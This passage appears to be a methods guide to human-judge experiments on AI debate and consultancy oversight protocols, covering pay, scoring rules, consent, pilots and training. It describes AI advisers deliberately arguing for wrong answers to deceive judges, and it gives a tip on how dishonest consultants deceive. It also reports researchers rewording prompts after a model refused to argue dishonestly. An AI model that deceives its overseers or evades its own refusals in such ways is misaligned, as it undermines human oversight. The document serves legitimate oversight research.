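The safest checks come before random assignment, when a judge's condition can't affect who passes. Reading tests and questions about the general instructions can go there. Time limits and questions about the debate have to come after assignment, so researchers should count the exclusions they cause in each condition and rerun the analysis with everyone except proven bots. Dropping 8% of a group can change its accuracy by at most eight points, and usually by much less. If the protocol's advantage disappears when the excluded judges are added back, it may have come from the exclusion rule.

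## Paying participants and rewarding accuracy

Attention checks catch careless judges after they have done the work, but pay may influence how carefully they do it. Researchers therefore have to decide how much to pay judges for their time and whether to pay more for correct judgments.

| Study | Base pay | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour | None |
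| Michael and colleagues | An hourly wage | A place on a leaderboard |
| Khan and colleagues | $35 an hour | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | £18.16 for about an hour | £6 if the judge's questioning strategy helped a model |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | $17.50 per question | $15 per correct answer, second wave only |
| Liu and colleagues | $4.50 for 15 minutes ($18 an hour) | $0.50 for the right verdict |

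Researchers rarely explain how they set participants' pay. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI help. Of these, 47 combined base pay with a bonus. Most gave no reason for the amounts, though a few cited a minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate.

Base pay should be a fair wage by itself, because a judge can work hard and still be wrong, especially when an AI is trying to mislead them. It should also cover all the time the study takes. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour for training and testing as well as for the experiment. Hourly pay also covers waiting, which matters in their interactive debates, where the software took 30 to 60 seconds to generate each new round.

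When researchers pay a fixed sum, the actual hourly rate can differ from the intended one if they misjudge how long the task takes. Rahman and colleagues report paying about $16 an hour for their screening survey. But they paid $1,480 for 650 responses, or about $2.28 each, and the median response took 9.5 minutes, so the rate was about $14.40 an hour. Researchers can time the task in a pilot and top up everyone's pay if people take longer than expected.

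Accuracy bonuses can make pay unequal between conditions. If each correct answer earns $1, judges who are right 84% of the time with debate will earn on average ten cents more per question than judges who are right 74% of the time with consultancy, even though they were assigned to conditions at random. This is another reason to keep the bonus small compared with the base pay.

Participants should know that a wrong verdict won't cost them their base pay. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, researchers can reject a person's work, which leaves them unpaid and lowers their approval rating. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found signs that fear of rejection makes people work harder. For $0.50 each, 1,000 workers proofread an article with 20 planted typos. Workers told that finding one typo would guarantee the $0.50 found 1.5 fewer typos on average than workers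 given no guarantee. But among workers who could also earn a $1 bonus for finding enough typos, the guarantee made no significant difference. This suggests that researchers can guarantee base pay and use a bonus to encourage effort.

### Consent, ethics review and misleading advisers

Researchers at universities usually need an ethics board to look at a study before they recruit anyone, and some companies have boards too. Microsoft Research's board approved the experiments by Ho and colleagues, and an institutional board approved the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues. The university board for Liu and colleagues decided that their study didn't formally count as human-subjects research and so didn't need a full review. Boards differ on which studies need full review, so researchers should ask theirs before assuming that a study is exempt.

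Participants also need to give informed consent, which means agreeing to take part after learning what the study involves. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave participants an information sheet, got their written consent, and asked them to record their screens while researching each question. A screen recording can capture private messages or open tabs, so the consent form should include who will watch the recordings and when the researchers will delete them.

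Oversight studies raise a special problem because the AI adviser may be trying to deceive the participant. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, the consultant could cite misinformation about COVID-19 and was instructed to put winning above complete honesty. In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one, and in about half of those sessions the judge ended up with the wrong answer. A participant could leave such a study with a false belief about their health, thinking that a university had endorsed it.

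Researchers should warn participants beforehand that they may see false claims, and correct those claims afterwards. The warning doesn't have to reveal which answers are wrong. For consultancy, the instructions could read, "We tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong about half the time." The warning may make judges more sceptical, but real overseers also know that an AI can be wrong. Without the warning, the study may measure how much participants trust the university running it.

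Researchers can reasonably withhold some details until participants have given their verdicts. Liu and colleagues didn't reveal that they were studying manipulative rhetoric until participants had named a culprit. Participants who could then identify the side that used it had chosen that side 48% of the time, while everyone else had chosen it 63% of the time. An early warning might therefore have weakened the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The risk was also small, since the debates were about fictional detective stories and the researchers had left out stories about serious crimes. Withholding details is harder to justify in a study of medical claims.

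Michael et al. and Bowman et al. showed judges the right answer after every question, which corrects false beliefs immediately but also helps judges learn from their mistakes. Researchers who don't want judges to learn during the study can send everyone all the answers afterward.

### Paying for right answers

The simplest reward is a bonus for each correct verdict. Liu and colleagues paid judges $0.50 for naming the real culprit out of two suspects. A judge who guesses earns $0.25 on average, and one who reads closely enough to be right 60% of the time earns only $0.05 more.

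When the AI is usually right, a bonus for correct answers also rewards judges for accepting whatever it says. In the second wave of their second study, Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer on 45 questions. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a judge could expect $11.25 per question by always agreeing with it. Suppose 20 minutes of research per question would let the judge catch half of the AI's mistakes without rejecting any right answers. The judge's accuracy would rise to 87.5% and the expected bonus to about $13.13, so the research would earn them less than $2 extra per question.

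The results fit this arithmetic. Judges who saw only the AI's answer, without the extra list of research questions, were right 74% of the time in both the wave with the bonus and the wave without it. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random and also rewrote the instructions between waves.

Paying judges more for catching a mistake than for accepting a right answer would encourage them to research answers, but it would also change when they should reject one. If a caught mistake pays three times as much, a judge who wants to earn the most will reject any answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. Judges would then reject some answers they think are probably right, so the researcher would also need to ask how likely they think each answer is to be wrong.

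A plain accuracy bonus also gives judges no reason to report their confidence honestly. A judge who is 55% sure earns the same whether they report 55% or 99%. Researchers who want to use the confidence ratings can tie pay to them with a proper scoring rule.

### Why scoring rules reward honest confidence

Suppose a judge believes that answer A is right with probability p but reports probability r. Under the logarithmic rule, the judge scores log₂(r) if A is right and log₂(1 − r) if it is wrong. The expected score is

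E(r) = p log₂(r) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r)

To find the best report, we can take the slope of this expression with respect to r:

E′(r) = [p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r)] ÷ ln 2

The slope is zero when p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, which simplifies to r = p. It is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score is highest when the judge reports exactly what they believe.

The quadratic rule pays a share of a fixed bonus. With a $1 bonus, the judge earns 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if A is right and 1 − r² dollars if it is wrong. The expected payment is

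E(r) = p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p + 2pr − r²

Under the quadratic scoring rule, if a participant believes the probability is p and reports r, the slope of the expected payment is 2(p − r), which is zero at r = p. Reporting r instead of p lowers the expected payment by (r − p)² dollars. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) reports an experiment that used this rule. Participants stated the chance that a message was truthful, to the nearest tenth, and earned up to 100 points under the rule. At the end, the researchers paid a bonus to ten people picked at random.

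Here is what a judge who is 70% sure of an answer can expect from different reports:

| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic score | Expected payment under a $1 quadratic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 75 cents |
| 60% | −0.91 | 78 cents |
| 70% | −0.88 | 79 cents |
| 80% | −0.92 | 78 cents |
| 95% | −1.35 | 73 cents |
| 99% | −2.00 | 71 cents |

Reporting 95% lowers the judge's expected logarithmic score from −0.88 to −1.35 bits (the unit for base-2 logarithms). Under the quadratic rule, the same exaggeration costs only about six cents.

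The logarithmic rule looks much harsher partly because its scores are in bits rather than money. Researchers can't pay people negative amounts, so they have to rescale the scores. If the software caps reports at 99%, scores run from about −6.64 to −0.01, and mapping that range onto $1 makes each bit worth about 15 cents. Exaggerating to 95% then costs the judge about seven cents. With the 95% cap that Khan and colleagues used, a bit is worth about 24 cents and the same exaggeration costs 11 cents.

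Under the quadratic rule, a report that is ten points too high or too low lowers the expected payment by only one cent, which someone on $18 an hour earns in two seconds. The rule also gives judges less reason to look for evidence than a plain bonus of the same size. If a judge's honest confidence rises from 70% to 90%, their expected payment rises by 12 cents under the quadratic rule and by 20 cents under a bonus of $1 for a right answer. A plain bonus is therefore better for encouraging effort, but a scoring rule makes more sense when the study needs honest probabilities.

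Paying for both a verdict and a confidence rating can reward judges for choosing an answer they think is wrong. Suppose a question has four options, and a judge thinks their chances of being right are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The researcher asks how likely the chosen answer is to be right and pays by the quadratic rule. A judge who picks the best option and honestly reports 40% can expect 76 cents, but one who picks the worst option and honestly reports 10% can expect 91 cents. The researcher would have to add a bonus of more than 50 cents for a right answer to give the best option the highest expected pay. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies payments that avoid this problem. With these payments, researchers can truthfully tell people that they can expect to earn the most by choosing the answer they think is best and reporting their real confidence.

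This problem doesn't arise in the usual two-option question, because being 70% sure of one answer is the same as being 30% sure of the other.

### A leaderboard, and the price of another round

Michael and colleagues scored judges with a logarithmic rule but paid them an hourly wage regardless of score. They ranked judges by average score and asked them to maximize it. The screen showed judges the score they would get if each answer were correct, given the probabilities they had entered.

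A leaderboard costs nothing and doesn't make anyone's income depend on luck. But judges who want to come first may not try to maximize their expected score. A judge in second place with one debate left might have a better chance of finishing first by reporting 99% than by reporting an honest 80%. Averaging scores over many debates makes this gamble less useful, since one lucky answer barely changes the average.

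The score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, also deducted 0.05 bits for each extra round, so asking for another round was worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn at least that much from it.

Suppose a judge is at 70% and expects the next round to move them to 80% or 60% with equal probability. An honest judge's expected score is −0.72 at 80% and −0.97 at 60%, averaging about −0.85, compared with −0.88 for stopping now. The round would raise the judge's expected score by about 0.035, less than the 0.05 deducted for taking it, so the judge should stop. If the round could move them to 85% or 55% instead, the gain would be 0.08, and they should continue. The break-even point is a move of about 12 percentage points either way. Above about 99.4%, a judge should always stop, because even complete certainty would add less than 0.05.

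This calculation covers only the next round. A judge might reasonably pay for an uninformative round if they expect the one after it to settle the question. In practice, some judges made mistakes by stopping too early. The hourly wage gave them a reason to continue, since a longer debate meant more paid time.

Michael and colleagues also scored debaters, using the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their side. They didn't penalize debaters for extra rounds, because that would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by making worse arguments.

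### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score during training to encourage honest confidence. The judges found it confusing, and many concluded that always giving maximum confidence would get the best score. The researchers removed the score, asked judges in plain words to give well-calibrated confidence, and had them practise with a calibration game. In the main experiment, the judges were well calibrated with flat pay and no score, though this may be because of the practice.

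The judges' mistake is understandable because they were right most of the time, and whenever they were right, a higher confidence would have scored better. On a $1 scale, a judge who is 88% sure but always reports 95% loses about half a cent per question, which is too little to notice over 24 training questions.

Even people who understand the formula may have a reason to misreport their beliefs. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that most scoring rules reward honesty only if people are neutral about risk and, apart from the money, don't care which answer is true. Under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk have a reason to report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe, because a report of exactly 50% pays 75 cents whatever happens.

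Economists can keep people's attitudes to risk from distorting their reports by paying in chances to win a prize. A judge whose report would have earned 79 cents instead gets a 79% chance of winning $1. Everyone prefers a better chance of winning, however they feel about risk, so the honest report is still the best one. *M Equilibrium* (2018) describes an experiment that used this method because dislike of risk distorts reports under the quadratic rule.

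The method is easy to program. The computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 100. If the judge's answer is right, they win when at least one number is no higher than their stated percentage. If the answer is wrong, they win when at least one number is above it. The chances of winning are 1 − (1 − r)² for a right answer and 1 − r² for a wrong one, where r is the stated percentage written as a fraction.

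Lotteries don't help when people care which answer is true. Someone who has spent years arguing that masks don't work may value a dollar differently depending on whether that turns out to be true. *Identification of misreported beliefs* calls this perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people for their beliefs. It probably matters little for a question about an obscure science fiction story, but it could matter a lot in a study like the one by Rahman and colleagues, who recruited people because of their views on COVID-19.

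Experiments suggest the lottery method also fails for simpler reasons. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested it in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022). Participants reported their beliefs less truthfully when they had more information about the incentives, and they tended to err towards the middle of the scale. When people chose directly among the payments the rule offers, most didn't choose the one that was best for them.

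These participants erred towards the middle, whereas the judges trained by Khan and colleagues thought they should give extreme answers. Researchers therefore can't assume that a scoring rule pushes everyone's reports in the same direction and correct for it afterwards. It's probably best to tell participants, if it is true, that they will earn the most by reporting what they believe, and to show the formula only to those who ask.

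### Whether bonuses make judges more accurate

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues told about half of the 192 crowdworkers, chosen at random, that they could earn a £6 bonus, a third of their base pay. The others were also eligible but weren't told. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on how often the crowdworkers were right, how much probability they gave to the correct answer, how far they followed the AI or how well calibrated they were.

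Unusually, the £6 bonus depended on how much a judge's conversations with the AI helped GPT-3.5, rather than on the judge's own accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 each judge's conversations and told it to imitate their questioning strategy on 72 similar questions. The judge earned the bonus if GPT-3.5's accuracy rose at least ten percentage points above its usual 75%. Nobody earned it, though one judge's conversations brought the model to 84.9%. Judges had no obvious way to work towards the bonus, and may have seen little connection between it and reading more carefully.

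The test was also small. Each person answered four questions, so each group gave about 384 judgements, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy of about nine percentage points. The test could easily have missed a bonus that raised accuracy by four or five points.

Studies of ordinary crowd work give a better idea of when bonuses help. In a proofreading task by Ho and colleagues, all workers got $0.50 in base pay. Those who could earn an extra $1 for finding 75% of the typos found by others caught 1.3 more typos on average than those who got only the base pay. Giving everyone the extra $1 unconditionally worked just as well but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. In another task, where workers looked for differences between pairs of pictures, those who could earn a bonus did better than those who got the higher pay unconditionally.

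Ho and colleagues found that a five-cent bonus on top of $0.50 in base pay had little effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. They also cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students did worse on IQ questions with a tiny bonus than with none. Liu and colleagues offered a $0.50 bonus, about 11% of base pay. In an earlier crowdwork study, a proportionally similar bonus of three cents on top of 30 cents made little difference, although 50 cents may be enough for people to notice.

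The target also has to be achievable. Proofreaders improved when the target was 25% or 75% of the typos that others had found, but not significantly when it was all of them, perhaps because some gave up. The ten-point target set by Recchia and colleagues may have had the same problem.

Bonuses did not improve accuracy on some tasks. Ho and colleagues had 400 workers transcribe short recordings of speakers with heavy accents, and offered some of them $1 for reaching a set level of accuracy. Workers without a bonus got about 75% of the words right, so they had room to improve, but the bonus didn't help. Extra effort probably didn't help workers make out words they couldn't understand. Bonuses helped only on tasks where people who spent more time did better work, which the researchers call effort-responsive.

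Extra effort may or may not help someone judge an AI. A judge who skims a debate and misses the decisive quotation can do better by rereading it, but a judge who doesn't know any contract law may be unable to tell a sound legal argument from a false one, however long they study it. Bowman and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers, yet they report that everyone made a serious effort and sent them pages of comments. A bonus would probably have added little for these participants. It is more useful with crowdworkers who might otherwise skim, but it also increases the temptation to ask a chatbot for the answer, especially for judges who are supposed to work alone.

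To find out which kind of task a study has, Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot with fixed pay and checking whether people who spend longer do better. In their proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while in the transcription task extra time made no significant difference.

An oversight researcher should compare the accuracy of slower and faster judges on the same questions. Harder questions tend to take longer and get more wrong answers, which can make effort look harmful when judges answer different questions. If the slower judges are no more accurate, the bonus money would be better spent on more judges.

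## Pilots, training and practice rounds

A small pilot is the cheapest way to find out whether a study can work at all. Before paying for hundreds of judgements, a researcher planning a debate or consultancy study needs to check that judges working alone do little better than guessing, that an AI defending a wrong answer can sometimes fool them, and that an AI defending a right answer can make a competent case. The researcher also needs to check that the official answers are correct. When Bowman and colleagues piloted their exam questions, they found recurring formatting errors, and the question set's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones.

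A pilot is too small to show whether the protocol itself works. Suppose judges are really right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In a pilot with 20 judgements of each, consultancy will do as well as debate or better more than a quarter of the time. A researcher who continues only when the pilot favours debate would abandon many good studies by chance. It's safer to decide whether to continue based on whether the setup works.

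### A project that ended after two pilots

In 2024, researchers at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge questions about code, to test debate with a wider knowledge gap than a hidden story provides. Each question showed a function (a short piece of a program), an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to pick the output the function would really produce. The functions came from HumanEval and APPS, two public sets of programming problems, and GPT-4 wrote the plausible wrong outputs.

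Judges could search the web, and they got help either from two models debating the answer or from one consultant, whom the researchers randomly assigned to defend one of the outputs. The researchers wanted to study AI systems that can exploit a person who knows less than they do. Consultancy was both a baseline for debate and a check on whether their models could do this. If they could, judges would often believe a consultant defending the wrong output, and accuracy in consultancy would be low.

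Each pilot had five judges, and each judge did two debates and two consultancies on the same four questions. The first pilot used the easier HumanEval problems, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and consultant. The second used harder APPS problems, of the kind used in job interviews, and switched to Claude 3 Opus.

The researchers tried several ways to get better arguments for the wrong answers. When the honest and dishonest models had different prompts, their arguments differed in style and formatting in ways a judge could spot, so the researchers gave both the same prompt. Claude 3 Opus refused to help when the prompt hinted at lying, so they removed those hints. For the second pilot, they gave the models an execution trace, which lists the steps a program takes as it runs, and had another copy of Claude alter the trace to fit the wrong output. The arguments improved slightly, but the models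 still made obvious mistakes.

The researchers then dropped the project in that form. On easy questions, the models couldn't argue competently for the wrong answer. On hard questions, they made too many mistakes on both sides. The judges' high accuracy with consultancy was the warning sign, because it meant the dishonest consultants weren't fooling them. The researchers didn't count this as evidence against debate, because debate is supposed to help against persuasive liars and their models weren't persuasive. A full study would probably have found little or no advantage for debate, as Michael and colleagues did with GPT-4.

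Khan and colleagues ran into a similar problem with exam questions. Models assigned the wrong answer often conceded or admitted to an error in their own solution. If the dishonest debater always gives up, judges will always be right, but the protocol will be useless. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend improving debaters based on how often they persuade the judge, not how often the judge is right.

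Current models would make far fewer mistakes on the same problems, but a model that codes well may still refuse to defend a wrong output, or defend it badly. The researchers suggested trying models trained to follow instructions without also being trained to refuse harmful ones, which AI companies sometimes have.

A researcher can write down a stopping rule before the pilot begins, such as stopping the study or changing the model if judges catch at least nine of ten lies. The pilot should include at least ten dishonest consultancies, because only these show whether the AI can fool people. If the consultant really fools people 40% of the time, as the human consultants did in the study by Michael and colleagues, this rule would wrongly stop the study less than 5% of the time. If the consultant fools people only 10% of the time, the rule would stop it 74% of the time. These figures assume independent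 judgements, so the ten consultancies should cover several judges and questions.

### Refining the protocol

Pilots also help researchers choose the details of a protocol. Michael and colleagues began with themselves as participants in autumn 2022. They first tried debates in which the judge asked no questions and the debaters continued until they both agreed to stop. Judges sometimes had basic confusions that nobody addressed, and honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. The researchers therefore let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop.

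They also chose the penalty for each extra round at this stage. They calculated that a judge at 90% confidence would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only about two points, so they expected judges to keep going until they were sure. Even so, the judge had stopped after a single round in a quarter of the main study's debates that ended in a wrong verdict. The researchers suspect their calculation left out the judge's own time and effort. It took them nearly a year to get from the first pilots to final results.

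Khan and colleagues refined their setup with the judges they had already trained. They gave these judges seven batches of questions over five weeks and changed something each time. In some batches, judges read a finished transcript. In others, called interactive, they could comment or ask questions between rounds.

| Start (2023) | Questions | Judgements | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | 32 | 567 | First test, with GPT-4 and both kinds of transcript |
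| 15 November | 16 | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo writes four drafts of each argument, and another model picks the most persuasive |
| 16 November | 16 | 170 | New prompt tells debaters to clash more |
| 24 November | 16 | 336 | Debaters revise their arguments after AI criticism; no consultancies |
| 30 November | 32 | 578 | Short arguments (80–110 words) compared with long ones (300–350 words); new prompts and a new model to pick drafts |
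| 7 December | 16 | 318 | Consultants get twice as many words as each debater; new debater prompt |
| 12 December | 16 | 241 | Interactive only; new consultant prompt and more drafts |

The sixth batch tested whether debate did better than consultancy only because its transcripts were longer. Two debaters who each write as much as one consultant give the judge twice as much to read. The researchers therefore limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300. Debate still did better, as it did in every batch that included both protocols.

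Every batch needed new questions because a judge couldn't see the same question twice or two questions about the same story. These restrictions and other filters left only 200 usable questions. The seven batches used 144 of them, about three times the 47 in the final test. Researchers who plan to refine a protocol with human judges should expect to use more questions on refinement than in the main study.

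Changing the questions also makes it hard to tell which changes helped. Accuracy with finished debate transcripts ranged from 86% to 92% across the experiments, but some batches may have had easier questions, and several batches changed more than one thing. Only the fifth batch compared two versions of the arguments side by side. A researcher who wants to know whether a change works should also compare the old and new versions within a batch, assigning them at random.

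It's best to set aside the questions for the main study before piloting begins. Researchers learn from pilot questions too, and may tune their prompts to them without noticing. Bowman and colleagues did a lot of piloting themselves and talked at length with their workers, so they used another part of each question set instead of the official test questions.

Researchers can find some problems without paid judges. Khan and colleagues advise researchers to judge debates themselves without knowing the answers. When they did this, they quickly noticed debaters who repeated quotations, ignored their opponent or gave up. Asking judges for feedback also costs little. After the fourth batch, 16 of the 21 judges filled in a feedback form. Three quarters of them found debates easier to judge than consultancies, and 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

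### How much training to give

Training ranges from a few minutes to several weeks, mostly depending on how much work each judge will do afterwards.

| Study | Training | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A week with 24 questions, and later one to two hours of calibration practice | Seven batches of questions, then a four-week test |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | A tutorial, with a median length of 18 minutes | Four questions in about 29 minutes |
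| Liu and colleagues | Instructions, a comprehension check and one practice round | One debate |

Khan and colleagues divided their 24 training questions equally among four protocols, and judges saw the correct answer after each question. The judges then answered another 24 questions in the screening test and an average of about 112 in the seven batches, so a typical judge had answered about 160 questions by the start of the final test. They reached 88% accuracy with debate after a lot of practice, and a newcomer would probably do worse.

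In the study by Liu and colleagues, each judge got immediate feedback on the practice round and then judged a single debate. This is enough to teach people how the screen works and what a debate looks like, but not how to judge well. Manipulative rhetoric influenced verdicts in the study, and judges who had already worked through 160 questions might resist it better. Researchers could test this by running the same debates with new and experienced judges.

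Recchia and colleagues taught people how to question an AI in a tutorial. They borrowed strategies that the workers hired by Bowman and colleagues had found useful, such as asking for specific facts before asking the whole question, and asking about each answer as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. They also suggested asking the AI for its detailed reasoning. The tutorial took more than a third of the combined time participants spent on the tutorial and questions, but participants still scored lower than the AI alone.

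That result doesn't prove that the advice was useless, because there was no untrained group for comparison. The original workers had also practised on 100 questions, seeing the right answer each time, while these participants had four questions. The strategies also may not have been the reason for the original workers' success. To find out whether training works, researchers need to give it to a random half of the judges.

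Researchers can also use the mistakes in a pilot to decide what to teach, or whether teaching will help. Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong verdicts in their final test and labelled the causes. In debates, 67% involved the honest debater choosing quotations poorly, which judges could do little about. About a quarter involved a judge who misread the debate or missed key evidence. Even if training had prevented every mistake by judges, accuracy in debates would have risen by only about four points, from 88% to 92%. In consultancies, 74% of the wrong verdicts involved a judge who couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Training in how to ask questions might help more there.

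Liu and colleagues analysed the written explanations of 242 participants. Those who focused on physical evidence, such as objects found at the scene, named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Telling judges to focus on physical evidence might help, though perhaps not by as much, because the people who already do so may just be more careful readers. A pilot could easily test this instruction.

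### Whether to show judges the right answers

Judges learn faster if they find out after each question whether they were right, because they can see which ways of questioning an AI work and drop the ones that don't. But real overseers won't get this feedback, because nobody will have the answers. A study that gives feedback may therefore overstate how well people would do in practice, but without it the study may test people who haven't yet learned the job.

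Bowman and colleagues showed their workers the correct answer after every question to encourage them to try many strategies. The questions covered varied enough subjects that the researchers didn't expect one answer to help with the next. But they acknowledge that this feedback removes one of the main difficulties of oversight, which is knowing when a method has become reliable enough to use. For later work, they planned to let people practise on a different task from the one in the study.

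Michael and colleagues showed judges the answer after every debate. They wanted to know how well debate works when everyone involved is skilled at it, and they had time for only a few hundred debates, so they needed people to improve quickly. They also held regular group sessions to discuss debates that had gone wrong, but discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it, to keep answers from leaking.

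Judges in these sessions learned to describe a possible explanation that favoured the other answer and make the consultant disprove it, and to ask for more of the text around a quotation. Participants took turns as judges and consultants, so they also discussed how to deceive. One tip for dishonest consultants was to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

Khan and colleagues gave judges feedback only during the training week, on easier questions about magazine articles. Judges never saw an answer to any of the hard questions about science fiction stories, including those in the screening test and the seven batches. This approach came closest to real oversight, where a company might train overseers on questions it can already answer and then use them on questions it can't. It is the best of the three approaches for most studies, though it requires a second set of questions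 similar enough to teach the skill.

Feedback can also teach judges things unrelated to judging arguments. In open consultancy, where the AI defends the answer it believes, judges who see the correct answers will soon work out roughly how often the AI is right. If that is 75% of the time, they may learn to just agree with it. Showing the answers only in training doesn't prevent this if the AI is equally accurate afterwards. A researcher can instead tell every judge the AI's accuracy at the start, so that feedback gives them no new information about it.

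Even without feedback, judges who know that exactly half of their consultants will be wrong may agree with the first several and then start to distrust the next one. Khan and colleagues avoided this by randomly choosing a side for each consultancy independently. Some judges then faced more dishonest consultants than others, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two.

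### Practising confidence

Judges can practise stating their confidence separately from judging arguments. Khan and colleagues had their judges play a calibration game on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for one to two hours and paid them their normal hourly rate. In the final test, the judges were slightly underconfident in debates.

Telling judges the right answers may not be enough to make them well calibrated. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues got this feedback but were still overconfident when they reported confidence of 90% or more. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. The two studies also differed in their judges, their debaters and the highest confidence they allowed, so this doesn't show that the calibration game works better.

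Bowman and colleagues gave no calibration training but expect it would have helped. When their assisted workers voted on exam questions and the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the group was right only 81% of the time. Better calibration could also make the group's answers more accurate, since the vote gave more weight to confident workers.

General-knowledge questions suit this practice because they are quick to answer and don't use up any of the study's own questions. Judges need to answer many of them. With only 20 answers at 80% confidence, the standard error on accuracy is about nine percentage points, so the game's feedback could easily lead a well-calibrated person to become more or less confident because of chance. Calibration learned on trivia may not carry over to debates, so a pilot should check judges' calibration on the real task.

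### Improvement and fatigue

Judges may improve during a long study as they learn the task, or get worse as they tire. Bowman and colleagues reported an average gain of 0.7% from the first half to the second, with five workers improving and three not. With 50 questions in each half, chance alone could move the average by about six points in either direction, so the workers may have learned a fair amount or nothing.

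Comparing the first and second halves of a study can also miss early learning. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on their first five questions and 76% of the time after that. In a study with 100 questions, they will average 74.4% in the first half and 76% in the second. The gap is only 1.6 points, although judges improved by 16 points after the first five questions.

Researchers can check whether judges had enough practice by plotting accuracy against trial number, meaning a question's place in the order a judge saw. With 40 judges, each point on the plot averages 40 judgements and has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so researchers should group the trials into blocks of about five. If accuracy rises over the first block or two and then levels off, the judges needed more practice. Researchers can then add practice questions to the next study, or report the results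 with and without the early trials.

This plot makes sense only if each judge sees the questions in a different random order. Otherwise, a run of hard questions near the end would look like fatigue. Khan and colleagues randomised the order for each judge and assigned questions to protocols with a Latin square. With four protocols, for example, the first judge might get question 1 as a debate and the second might get it as a consultancy, while each judge rotates through all four protocols. Every protocol then gets a similar mix of judges and questions.

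Researchers should also randomise the order of conditions, as in the worked assignment earlier, but this can't remove a difference in how quickly people learn each protocol. If consultancy takes longer to master than debate, a short study will make debate look better than a long one would. To look for this, researchers can add trial number to the mixed-effects model:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁D + β₂ log(t) + β₃D log(t) + uⱼ + w_q

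Here t is the trial number, and D, uⱼ and w_q are defined as before. The logarithm gives early trials a larger effect, since people usually learn most at the start. β₁ is debate's advantage on the first trial, β₂ is how fast judges improve at consultancy, and β₃ is how much faster or slower they improve at debate. Estimating β₃ precisely takes a lot of data, so most studies can use it only as a warning sign.

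Steady accuracy across trials doesn't rule out fatigue, because improvement from practice can hide it. Researchers should also record how long each judgement takes. Judges who speed up and stay accurate are probably getting more skilled, while those who speed up and make more mistakes are probably getting tired or bored. For judges who work over several weeks, it helps to number the trials within each session as well, since tiredness should disappear after a break but skill shouldn't.

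### Using trained judges again

Judges trained for one project may be worth hiring again for another, and they are a good choice for pilots. The coding-debate team hired five people who had worked for Khan and colleagues and needed little instruction beyond the basic setup. This saved the team weeks of training and let them find out quickly that their setup didn't work.

But trained judges bring habits from earlier debates. Judges of the story debates had learned to rely on verified quotations, and a debate about code has no story to quote. In the coding pilots, judges could search the web but visited fewer than one website per question on average. Perhaps they were used to deciding from the transcript alone, though people who had never judged a debate might have searched just as little.

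Experienced judges also can't stand in for novices, and they can't judge questions they have already seen. A team that plans to reuse its judges should therefore record every question and protocol each judge has seen. It should also include some new judges in the main study, trained the same way, to check whether the results depend on experience from the earlier project.

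## Setting time limits and session length

A pilot also shows how long people take, which researchers need to know before they set a time limit. They control judges' time for three reasons. A short limit can make a task too hard for people to do alone. A cap on rounds or words can simulate oversight by someone who has many outputs to check and little time for each. A minimum viewing time can stop people from skimming.

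### Limits that make a task too hard to do alone

Bowman and colleagues used a time limit to put their judges at a disadvantage. Workers had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At an ordinary reading pace of 240 words a minute, they could read about a quarter of it, while the model had the whole story. When the time ran out, the software submitted whatever answer the worker had selected.

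A time limit lets judges check what the AI tells them, which they can't do when the story is hidden. Workers asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the story for it. Someone overseeing an AI that has read a very long contract would be in much the same position. But a time limit affects people unequally. For example, the researchers excluded a speed-reader from their results.

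The time limit also seems to have changed how workers questioned the model. Their conversations averaged 6.3 turns on the stories and 10.9 on the exam questions, which had no timer. They restarted the conversation an average of 0.1 times per story question and 2.0 times per exam question. Workers on the exam questions had learned to ask about each answer in a fresh conversation, but workers on the stories rarely did. A strict limit can therefore leave judges no time to use the methods a researcher wants to test.

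Time limits can also help researchers choose questions. Michael and colleagues took their stories and questions from QuALITY, a dataset whose questions were tested on readers who had 45 seconds with each story, enough time to read less than 4% of it. If most of the five timed readers got a question wrong, it went into the dataset's hard subset. This removes most questions that a quick keyword search would answer. From the hard subset, Michael and colleagues kept only questions that untimed readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that one quotation couldn't easily settle a debate. The 45-second limit did not apply to their own judges, because the judges never saw the stories.

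### Early debates against the clock

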